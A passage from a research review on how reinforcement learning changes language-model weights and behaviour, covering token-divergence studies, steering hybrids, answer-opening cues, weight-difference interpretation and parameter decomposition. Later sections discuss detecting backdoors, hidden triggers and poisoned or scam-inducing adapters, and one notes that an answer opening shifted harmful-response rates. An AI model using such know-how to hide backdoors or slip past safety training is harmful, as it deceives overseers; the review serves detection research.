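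That study also found that routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked very selective when the researchers tested them only on the tokens the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. The researchers haven't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on the token's identity. Their results also don't test the 90 percent claim, because the number of neurons a model needs doesn't show how many meanings each neuron has.

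Another problem, which Nanda raises with safety in mind, is that even if we can explain part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that the explanation is complete. testingthewaters (2026) similarly argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the findings depend on the prompts used to test the neurons. This matters for RL because reasoning models write long solutions full of checking and backtracking. A label based on ordinary web text could miss a role that the neuron has only in those solutions.

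Goodfire itself has also presented evidence that some concepts don't fit in a single neuron or direction. Its *the world inside neural networks* describes how the days of the week lie around a loop in the activations. If the directions for the seven days are evenly spaced in a plane, Monday's and Tuesday's are only about 51 degrees apart, so a change aimed at Monday's direction also changes the response to Tuesday by about 60 percent as much. This overlap would come from the structure of the concept, not from unrelated features sharing limited space.

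### What clean neurons would mean for a weight difference

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If every neuron represented a different concept, their output directions would have to overlap. The next layer would read these overlapping directions, so changing a single entry in one row of its weights could still alter its response to many concepts. The Goodfire results may therefore support using neurons as units of interpretation without supporting the same use of individual weights.

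They would, however, give researchers a way to describe an RL update. In a modern feed-forward part, neuron $i$ adds the vector $a_i(x)\,d_i$ to the residual stream, where

$$a_i(x)=\operatorname{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices, $d_i$ is its column in the down matrix, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If a prime marks the values after RL, the change in the neuron's contribution for the same input is

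$$a_i'(x)\,d_i'-a_i(x)\,d_i=\underbrace{\big(a_i'(x)-a_i(x)\big)\,d_i}_{\text{same output, used differently}}+\underbrace{a_i'(x)\,(d_i'-d_i)}_{\text{new output}}.$$

Suppose a neuron in the starting model adds the word "Wait" after a suspicious calculation. If RL made it respond more strongly or in more places, the first term would be large, and the old label would explain much of the change. If RL changed which word the neuron adds, the second term would be large, and the neuron would need a new label. A researcher could run the same solutions through both versions of each neuron and rank the neurons by these terms. Ranking them by the number of changed weights would be less useful, because neurons with many small weights would tend to come first. Lee and colleagues also found, across layers, that the amount of weight change is a poor guide to the change in activations.

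Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, come closest to this approach. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model to find those behind a trained behaviour. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons learned in pretraining, which would make the old labels useful. But they studied models with hidden triggers, models with other deliberately trained problem behaviours, and models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, not ordinary models trained by RL to reason.

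Both sides are still extrapolating when it comes to RL updates. The toy models show how one weight can affect several features, but nobody appears to have measured how many features a typical changed weight affects in an RL-trained language model. The audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues describe neurons in finished models, some of which had been through RL. They don't show whether the neurons kept their meanings during RL, or whether a few neurons account for most of its effect. If RL instead made tiny adjustments to hundreds of thousands of neurons, the update could be too complicated to describe even if each neuron had a clear label.

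## How much of the model's behaviour does reinforcement learning change?

RL might leave most weights unchanged because it leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers can check this by giving the starting model and the RL model the same text and comparing their next-token predictions.

### Most next-token predictions stay the same

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with two models that had gone through RL from it. One of them used DAPO. The other, called SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter restraints. Each RL model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. At each position in these answers, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions:

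$$D_{\text{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' probability distributions over the next token. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if no token has a nonzero probability in both.

The divergence between the base model's predictions and the RL-trained model's was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. A version of the same base model trained with SFT diverged at noticeably more positions. These figures leave out some small changes, because the researchers kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 70 percent of the probability. If both models give the same token a probability above 70 percent, the divergence is exactly zero, even if RL raised that probability from 75 to 95 percent.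 But the pattern was similar when the researchers used the full predictions.

The base and RL models' predictions differed most at the start of an answer. They usually matched on numbers and mathematical operators, and differed more often on connecting words and words that direct the reasoning. Even where the predictions differed strongly, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. So RL mostly changed which of the already plausible continuations the model chose.

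To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write the answer and had the other choose the token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. After a fixed number of swaps, the first model finished the answer alone. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to reach the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024, not counting swaps where both models chose the same token.

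| Model writing the answer | Model supplying the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Inserting RL tokens into the base model's answers is the more convincing test, because random interference is unlikely to triple a model's accuracy. Inserting base tokens into the RL model's answers could lower accuracy just by disrupting the reasoning. On AIME 2025, SimpleRL's accuracy fell below 4 percent after about 31 swaps, which is lower than the base model's own score of about 5 percent, so disruption probably caused some of the drop.

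The swapping procedure needs few tokens from the RL model, but it still depends on the full model. It runs both models at every position to decide where to intervene, and all of the RL model's weights are used in choosing each inserted token.

### Knowing how and knowing when

A more demanding approach is to rebuild the RL model's behaviour from the base model and a few interpretable parts. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this on nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a "thinking" model trained from it to write out long reasoning. Four of the thinking models were trained with RL alone, four with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and one, QwQ-32B, with SFT followed by RL.

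They began by sorting each thinking model's reasoning into types of step, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. To find these types, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They limited it to between 5 and 50 features, where researchers often use many thousands, so that each would capture a broad type of sentence. A language model then named the features from example sentences. The final lists had 5 to 15 types. When they retrained one autoencoder with five different seeds, about 93 percent of the features matched between runs.

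For each type of step, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer. Wherever the two models would choose different tokens, the autoencoder reads the type of step from the thinking model's activations, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's. A small extra network sets the strength of the push. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

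$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{hybrid score}-\text{base score}}{\text{thinking score}-\text{base score}}.$$

The hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for the RL models across three sets of mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 percent for the distilled models, but the figures in their table average 11 percent only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average 8.5 percent. The cleanest comparison is between the three thinking models that share the Qwen2.5-32B base, shown here on MATH-500.

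| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model alone | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill 32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

Control experiments on two of the RL pairs show that the vectors' directions matter. The full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the type of step at random cut this to 20 to 28 percent, and random vectors of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered nothing for the 1.5-billion-weight model but 28 percent for the 32-billion-weight one.

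Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches it new ones. The claim about RL has good support, because the vectors act on the base model's own activations and carry too little information to encode answers. But the hybrid relies on the thinking model for timing at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the timing itself is simple.

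The average also combines different results for small and large models. On the two sets of harder problems, the hybrids recovered 83 to 107 percent of the gap for the two smallest RL models but only 49 to 60 percent for the two largest. About half of the larger models' improvement may therefore involve something other than timing. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores in the comparison with distillation could mean that their method failed to find good vectors, rather than that the base model lacked the skill.

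### The opening of the answer

Sometimes RL's effect on performance may depend mainly on the first few words of a response. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, 20 opening tokens were enough to bring a starting model close to the trained model's performance. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in the weight difference as well as in the text, using models that went straight from pretraining to RL.

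Their main example is Olmo-3-7B. Starting the base model's answer with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a published RL version. Their own 300-step GRPO run raised the probability of this opening from 14 to 65 percent. Given the same preceding text, the predictions of the base and RL models differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that.

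One model then wrote the opening and another wrote the rest. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line. In 99 percent of the RL model's answers, those two tokens were "Okay" and a comma.

| Model writing the opening | Model writing the rest | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |

The standard errors are about 1.4 points, so the small differences between the first two rows and between the last two may be chance, but the gap of more than 30 points between the two pairs is far too large to be. The base model and the RL model do about equally well when given the same opening, whether it is an RL opening or a base opening. On this test, nearly all of the improvement from RL therefore depends on how the answer begins.

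Opening with "Okay" improves accuracy because of what the model learned before RL. "Okay" begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training after replacing "okay" with "chicken" in the data. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37 percent accuracy, compared with 2 percent without the replacement. Ten random openings scored between 27 and 47 percent on the original base model, so an unusual opening isn't enough on its own. Some ineffective openings produced longer answers than "Okay", so extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

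Even when RL makes the opening more likely, it may do so only for the prompt format used in training. An RL-trained version of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model solved 89.7 percent of the problems when prompted in that format, but 54.3 percent when prompted in a different one. Supplying the opening with the different format raised the latter figure to 92.4 percent.

But the opening cue doesn't explain everything that RL did. On AIME 2024, Olmo-3-7B scored 12.0 percent without the cue and 23.3 percent with it, while the published RL model scored 35.2 percent. The cue recovered only about half of the gain on these harder problems. For Qwen3-14B, a different cue ("Alright,") matched RL even on AIME. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B.

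### Looking for the cue in the weight difference

Wang and colleagues looked for this opening in the weight difference from their own GRPO run on Olmo-3-7B. They don't say which RL model they used in the swapping experiment, but its score is almost identical to the published model's, so the behavioural and weight results may come from two different RL runs.

They had trained LoRA adapters of rank 64, which they multiplied out to get $\Delta W$ for each matrix. They examined the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down matrix in every layer, because these write directly to the residual stream. For an input $h$, each SVD component of $\Delta W$ adds $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot h)$ times its output direction $u_i$. To see which tokens that direction favours, they calculated

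$$z_i=W_U(\gamma\odot u_i),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token, and $\gamma$ contains the scaling factors from the last normalization. A high entry in $z_i$ means that the direction tends to raise that token's score. This is an approximation, because it skips any later layers and part of the normalization.

The two strongest components of the update to the last layer's down matrix contained 55.9 percent of its energy. Their output directions pointed toward versions of "Okay" and blank lines, and away from alternative openings such as "The".

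A component can be strong but inactive when the model begins its answer, so the researchers also measured each component's activity at that point. They took $f_i$, the average of $(\sigma_i\,v_i\cdot h)^2$ over the prompts, and calculated the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if one component produces all the activity and 2 if two contribute equally. It averaged 1.62 for the down matrices and 1.56 for the attention output matrices. In the second half of the network, the two most active components mostly favoured "Okay" and line breaks. In the early layers, they favoured unrelated fragments such as "Dram" and "Bryce".

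These results connect a change in the weights to a change in the text, but they lack important controls. The adapters limited the update to 64 directions. If all 64 were equally strong, a single random input would give a participation ratio of about 21. The real directions differ in strength, so the right baseline is lower, and the paper doesn't calculate it. It also doesn't give the token readout for random directions or for a run with random rewards. The meaningless fragments in the early layers are a rough substitute for these controls, since they show that the method doesn't always find the cue.

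RL made the opening more probable, so some part of $\Delta W$ had to raise its score. The strongest and most active directions turn out to do this, which makes them easy to find. One could test whether those directions also cause the improvement in mathematics by adding only them to the base model and letting it write its own opening.

Wang and colleagues instead designed a new weight change that makes the cue more likely. They altered only the last layer's down matrix, in the direction

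$$\Delta W\propto G\,C^{-1}.$$

Here $G$ is the gradient of the cue's log-probability, averaged over ten mathematics prompts. $C$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$ over the inputs $h$ that the matrix receives on ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the change's effect on such text. Scaling the change until the model gave the cue an average probability of 95 percent brought accuracy close to that of the base model with the cue supplied, for both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B.

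The edit did little damage elsewhere. Olmo's perplexity on web text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 0.04 percent, compared with 1.27 percent for a version without $C^{-1}$ and 0.41 percent for RL. So changing one matrix can produce much of RL's benefit. RL itself may not have worked this way, since the RL run updated matrices in every layer.

### Broad effects inside the network

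Measurements of the model's internal activity give a less tidy picture. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treated each model as a graph. The nodes are its attention and feed-forward blocks, and each edge carries one block's output to a later block. They estimated the importance of an edge with edge attribution patching:

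$$I(O,H)=-\langle\nabla_H\mathcal{L},\,O\rangle.$$

$O$ is the earlier block's output and $H$ is the later block's input. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the first part of its own answer. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if that edge were removed, and a single forward and backward pass through the network gives the estimate for every edge.

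The study compared four pairs of models with about seven billion weights. Each pair was an SFT model and the same model after GRPO, PPO or DPO. The study used only mathematics questions that both models answered correctly and at similar length, so a difference in accuracy could not explain the result.

The average strength of the edges rose by 19 percent in the DeepSeek-Math model after GRPO and by 14 percent in the Mistral model after PPO, measured on the MATH problems using the first tenth of the average answer length. The importance scores also became more varied and less dominated by a few extreme edges. In the DPO pair, the average strength changed by about 4 percent or less. But the average strength sometimes fell after online RL, as it did in DeepSeek-Math at three of the four answer lengths tested on a set of college mathematics problems.

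Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL makes the flow of information more redundant and flexible, and that this may help models generalize. They did not intervene on the edges to test this. Their measurements do show that RL's effects are not confined to one pathway that a researcher could isolate.

### Why the two pictures are compatible

Some of the broad internal change may arise because the two models wrote different answers. Zhang and colleagues measured each model on its own answer, whereas the token comparisons used identical text for both models. If RL changes only the opening of an answer, the model may go on to write a different solution, and the activations in every block will then differ even if RL had no effect on how the model processes the rest of the answer. Measuring both models on the same answers would separate the effect of different text from changes in how the model processes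 text.

Even when the models before and after RL are given the same text, a broad internal change can leave most predictions nearly the same. Suppose RL adds 2 to the score of one token relative to its only alternative, at every position. Where the two tokens were equally likely, the favoured token's probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. Where its probability was 0.1 percent, it rises to only 0.7 percent. Although the score changes equally everywhere, the generated text will usually change only where the two tokens had similar probabilities.

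A narrow change in behaviour can come from changes to many weights. A rank-one update can change every weight in a matrix and still affect the output only for certain inputs. If those inputs occur only at the start of an answer, the update will have much effect only there. The GRPO run by Wang and colleagues is probably an example. Multiplying out its adapters would give a weight difference with almost no exact zeros before rounding, yet the model's predictions changed mainly at the first two tokens. In the layer swaps by Zheng and colleagues, the weight changes were also spread across the network, but the behaviour depended mostly on the middle layers.

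Broad internal effects don't show how many weights changed either, because changing one weight in an early layer can alter the activations in all later layers. The edges in the study by Zhang and colleagues also join whole blocks with millions of weights each, so they don't show whether a few weights changed a lot or many changed a little.

The token comparisons are more useful for choosing which positions to examine. Averaging over a whole answer would mix the few positions where RL changes the outcome with hundreds where it does not. A researcher could instead record which components of $\Delta W$ are active where the two models disagree, as Wang and colleagues did for the opening.

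This evidence comes mainly from mathematics. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern of sparse changes on graduate-level science questions. On a set of programming problems, the mathematics cue raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 50 to 70 percent, about the same as the RL model's, but Qwen3-14B's cue lowered its score from 86 to 83 percent.

The opening of an answer can also affect safety, though Wang and colleagues tested this only on the base model. Olmo gave harmful responses to 42.4 percent of unsafe requests when the answer started with "Okay" and a comma, but to only 0.2 percent when a period and a blank line came before "Okay". These results don't show whether safety training with RL works by changing such openings.

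Wang and colleagues' own training runs were also short, at 300 steps, and started directly from base models. Longer or multi-stage training could add abilities that the starting model would not show with any opening. This may also be why spectral rewiring fell short on JustRL.

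## Can a weight difference be read without knowing what was trained?

A graft or a reversion tests only behaviours that a researcher has already chosen to measure. Suppose RL raised a model's mathematics score and also taught it to agree with anyone who claims to be a doctor. A researcher who grafted or reverted weights and measured only the mathematics score would miss the deference. If the weight difference is useful for interpretability, it should help researchers find such habits when they don't know what to look for.

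The simplest method is to exaggerate the difference and read what the model writes:

$$W(\alpha)=W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W,\qquad \alpha>1.$$

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a blog post by saladino93, describes a challenge to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the text contains a particular trigger. In the warm-up model, one singular value dominated the weight difference, and people on a forum suggested amplifying the difference to reveal the hidden behaviour. Amplification also exposed the leaking thinking mode in Qwen3-8B. But amplifying an update can simply damage the model, as Zheng and colleagues found, and it can be hard to tell a hidden behaviour from a malfunction.

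### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They began by fine-tuning one starting model in thousands of different ways, so that they knew what each version $M_i$ had learned and could write down the correct answer $y_i$ to a question $q$ about it. Then they trained a single LoRA adapter $A$ to minimize

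$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q),$$

where $\oplus$ means attaching the adapter to a model. The fine-tuned versions stay fixed during this training. The same adapter has to work on all of them, so it can't memorize one answer and must draw on whatever makes each version different. To examine a new fine-tuned model, a researcher attaches the adapter and asks the question.

For their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one weight differences. Each made the model bring up one topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these differences and tested it on the other 100 by asking the model, "What topic were you trained on?" Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter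 and 1.21 without it. When another model instead guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's replies to 20 general questions, the guesses scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training data included no triggers of that kind.

They made another 8,860 rank-8 differences by fine-tuning models on invented news. Each model learned from 100 stories about a single event, and a new adapter had to produce the headline, which did not appear in any of them. The table shows how each adapter did on both kinds of difference.

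| Model | What the difference contains | Adapter trained on topics | Adapter trained on news | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Hidden topic | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | News event | 1.25 | 4.22 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | Hidden topic | 4.82 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Gemma3-4B | News event | 1.08 | 4.56 | 1.00 |

Each adapter is almost useless on the kind of difference it wasn't trained on. So a researcher still needs to know what kind of thing was trained, such as a favourite topic or a news event, and learns only which topic or event it was. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training set and think a larger, more varied one might help.

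The method also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three digits instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right for any of five models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that a trigger may be inherently harder to recover, because a model can check whether a code is right without containing the code in a form it can write out, much as a computer can check a password without storing it.

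This failure is worrying for anyone who hopes to use the method on RL. Venhoff and colleagues found that RL mainly teaches a model *when* to use reasoning steps it already has, and these adapters could not reveal the conditions for a behaviour.

The weight differences in these tests came from training on example texts (SFT), so the scores are weak evidence of how well an adapter would read RL differences. High rank may not be the main obstacle, since an adapter trained only on rank-one differences did well on differences from full fine-tuning of Gemma3-4B, though less well on Qwen3-4B. The size of the update could matter more. RL updates can be far smaller than SFT updates, so an adapter trained on SFT differences might detect very little signal in RL differences.

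A version for RL would need thousands of RL runs with known effects. Each run could reward correct answers plus one arbitrary habit, such as checking every sum twice or ending with a question. That would take a lot of compute with ordinary RL, but updates as small as the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained might make it practical. The hard test would be to leave whole categories of habit out of the adapter's training and see whether it could still describe them.

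### Splitting the weights into working parts

Parameter decomposition requires no labelled examples. It tries to split a network's weights into components that each do one small job, so researchers can see which ones the network uses on a given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four requirements in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The components must add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few of them on any input, and removing any combination of the others should not change its output. Each component should also be as simple as possible.

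They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

As in SVD, each piece reads from $v_c$ and writes to $u_c$. But here the pieces can point in any direction, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can line up with features in superposition.

During training, a second network estimates which pieces matter for each input. The algorithm then weakens the rest by varying amounts and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. An earlier version chose those amounts at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the amounts that change the predictions most, which is why they call the method adversarial parameter decomposition. This search is more likely than random choice to expose two supposedly unneeded pieces with large, opposite effects, where removing both would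 do no harm but removing only one would ruin the prediction.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Goodfire, the company behind most of this research, counts about 10,000 subcomponents across the model's 24 matrices. Some have recognizable functions in attention. For example, one pair detects "it" followed by a form of "to be". As a proof of concept, the researchers also used the subcomponents to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

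Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the amount needed by splitting only what the model uses on chosen inputs into subcomponents. Everything else in each weight matrix goes into a catch-all component. On the chosen inputs, the algorithm weakens the catch-all in whatever way does the most harm, so the subcomponents have to account for the model's behaviour without relying on it. The algorithm also trains on ordinary text with the catch-all fully on, which discourages subcomponents that would disturb unrelated behaviour.

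They used the same four-layer model and targeted CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The targeted method took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A model built from only those 1,638 had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on other languages. An error of 0.6 is still sizeable, roughly what would result from cutting the probability of each token the original model predicts by 45 percent.

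A smaller target gave cleaner results. In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 248 subcomponents, some of which affected only one of the two lines. Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased its completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they swapped the output directions within two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They had not trained the decomposition for swaps, and they tried only these two pairs, so the result was not picked from many attempts. But they acknowledge that short memorized phrases are an easy target.

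It is unclear how well the adversarial method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three pretrained models, the largest of them Qwen-3-8B. Their own method ties each component to a feature in the activations. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62 percent of the time with their components and 20 percent of the time with those from the adversarial method, the same as guessing. However, Bushnaq and colleagues designed the adversarial method for a whole network, and this test applied it to only one matrix.

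### How to decompose an RL difference

These decompositions are all of pretrained models. Cao and colleagues suggest comparing the mechanisms of a fine-tuned model and its base model, but leave this to future work.

If we took the obvious approach of decomposing the starting model and the RL model separately and looking for components that don't match, most of the mismatches would probably have nothing to do with RL. Even decompositions of the same model don't match well. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed one four-layer model with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between the best-matching directions was only about 0.5.

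It would be better to leave the starting weights alone and decompose only the difference:

$$W(m)=W_0+\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top},\qquad \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}=\Delta W,\qquad 0\le m_c\le 1.$$

Setting every $m_c$ to 1 gives the RL model, and setting every $m_c$ to 0 gives the starting model. Training would optimize the pieces so that, on any input, reverting all but a few leaves the RL model's predictions unchanged. The starting weights replace the catch-all.

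RL differences look well suited to this because, as Meng and colleagues found, they leave most predictions almost unchanged. No piece of the difference should be needed for those predictions. Where the models before and after RL disagree, the pieces needed to reproduce the RL model's prediction would be candidates for what RL added. A researcher could collect the text on which each piece matters and look for a pattern, without naming a behaviour first.

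Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that if several mechanisms do the same job, the decomposition may keep one and lose the rest. Cai and colleagues' tests of single SVD components suggest that RL updates may contain this kind of redundancy. The pieces would also be hard to explain alone, since understanding a piece that strengthens an existing neuron requires knowing what that neuron does. Even a half-billion-weight model, which is small for RL research, is several times larger than any that Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed.

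### Asking a language model to read the weights

According to Hindustan Times, MIT PhD student Rikiya Takehi and his collaborators tried a more direct approach. They gave the weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced language model, and asked what the networks did. Their blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, reports that Astra could name the game that each of four networks had learned to play.

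Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights. But each input to these networks stood for one square of a board and one kind of object, so the first layer's weights formed a map of where things appeared. On three new games, Astra recovered the map but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it identified the nine holes but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

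The replication also included a test much closer to the problem of an unknown weight difference. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of language models or adapters as plain text, with no way to run code, and asked which of the two was poisoned or malicious. The models had 190 million parameters, and the poisoned ones wrote gibberish after a trigger word. The adapters were for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million parameters. Guessing would be right half the time.

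| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| A model with poisoned examples throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A clean model with extra training on poisoned examples | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor, at high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor, at very high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Astra never identified a trigger or described what a malicious model did. The model with extra training is the closest to an RL model, because it differed from the clean one by small changes spread over all the weights. Astra's score on it, 7 out of 10, could easily be luck, but Astra couldn't subtract one model from the other without code, so access to the difference itself might have helped. The adapters are weight differences, and Astra's score of 23 out of 32 on them is better than chance. But there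 were only four adapters, two harmless and two malicious, so a superficial regularity could explain the result. Astra relied partly on the harmless adapters being largest in the later attention layers.

Other evidence suggests that the form of the question matters. Kundu (2026) reports that in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two small Gemma models had learned to flatter the user. In Kundu's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right one in all six attempts when given the token embeddings and vocabulary as well. But that question named the behaviour. When Kundu asked more openly what language a text model had learned from, Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although only one of the three models had trained on English.

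### An edit that raised a mathematics score

The MIT group also had Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, which solved only 7.9 percent of the MATH-500 problems. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on practice problems for up to 50 forward passes, but it had no gradients. According to Kundu, it traced the model's tendency to repeat itself to one direction that the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19 wrote. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of the output matrix in each of these two layers. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the total, and the score rose to 48.1 percent.

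The other results suggest that those weights affect repetition rather than mathematics in particular. The edit cut the share of the model's answers that reached the 32,768-token limit from 93 to 33.1 percent. The model's score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0 to 62.3 percent. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, Astra produced no comparable gain. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, explains that the Gemma model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

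The Qwen model could also solve many of the problems already. In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), with thinking mode turned off, the unedited model scored 41.0 percent on MATH-500 and the model with Astra's edit scored 37.2 percent, a difference that may be chance. The test settings differed from MIT's, so subtracting these scores from 48.1 would not give the true gain. But most of the 40-point improvement must have come from letting the model finish answers it could already work out.

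Very different edits had a similar effect. In Kundu's replication, Claude left the middle layers alone. It rescaled the model's final normalization, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and adjusted the scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the thinking. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 6.7 to 58.1 percent, and the normalization change alone raised it to about 21 percent. *A Bias in Disguise* used gradient descent to find an edit of just 1,398 weights, and the edited model scored between 41 and 45 percent under tighter token limits. These edits can't all show where the model does mathematics, and probably none of them does.

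An RL update could raise a mathematics score in the same way, since rewarding correct answers also rewards finishing within the token limit. Before looking for a mathematical skill in a weight difference, researchers should check how many answers hit that limit before and after RL, and how well the starting model does with its thinking turned off.

### Whether sparse updates are easier to read

Astra's edit would be fairly easy to read from the weights, but only partly because it is sparse. It changes 64 complete columns in each of two matrices, and each column belongs to one neuron, so the mask identifies 128 neurons. The changes in each matrix are also multiples of a single direction, which SVD would find. An RL mask has neither advantage, because its entries are scattered over nearly every row and column.

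A network that Astra wrote from scratch to play the video game Breakout shows another way sparsity can help. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models separately translated it into short Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. A reader can ignore the zeros in that network because they mean there is no connection, but a zero in an RL weight difference means only that the weight didn't change, and the model still uses that weight.

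A sparse difference doesn't help Diff Interpretation Tuning, because the method runs the complete fine-tuned model and doesn't examine individual entries. Parameter decomposition searches for directions, and rounding could even make them harder to find by raising the rank of a simple change. A researcher decomposing an RL difference would do better to start from the 32-bit master weights, if the developer kept them.

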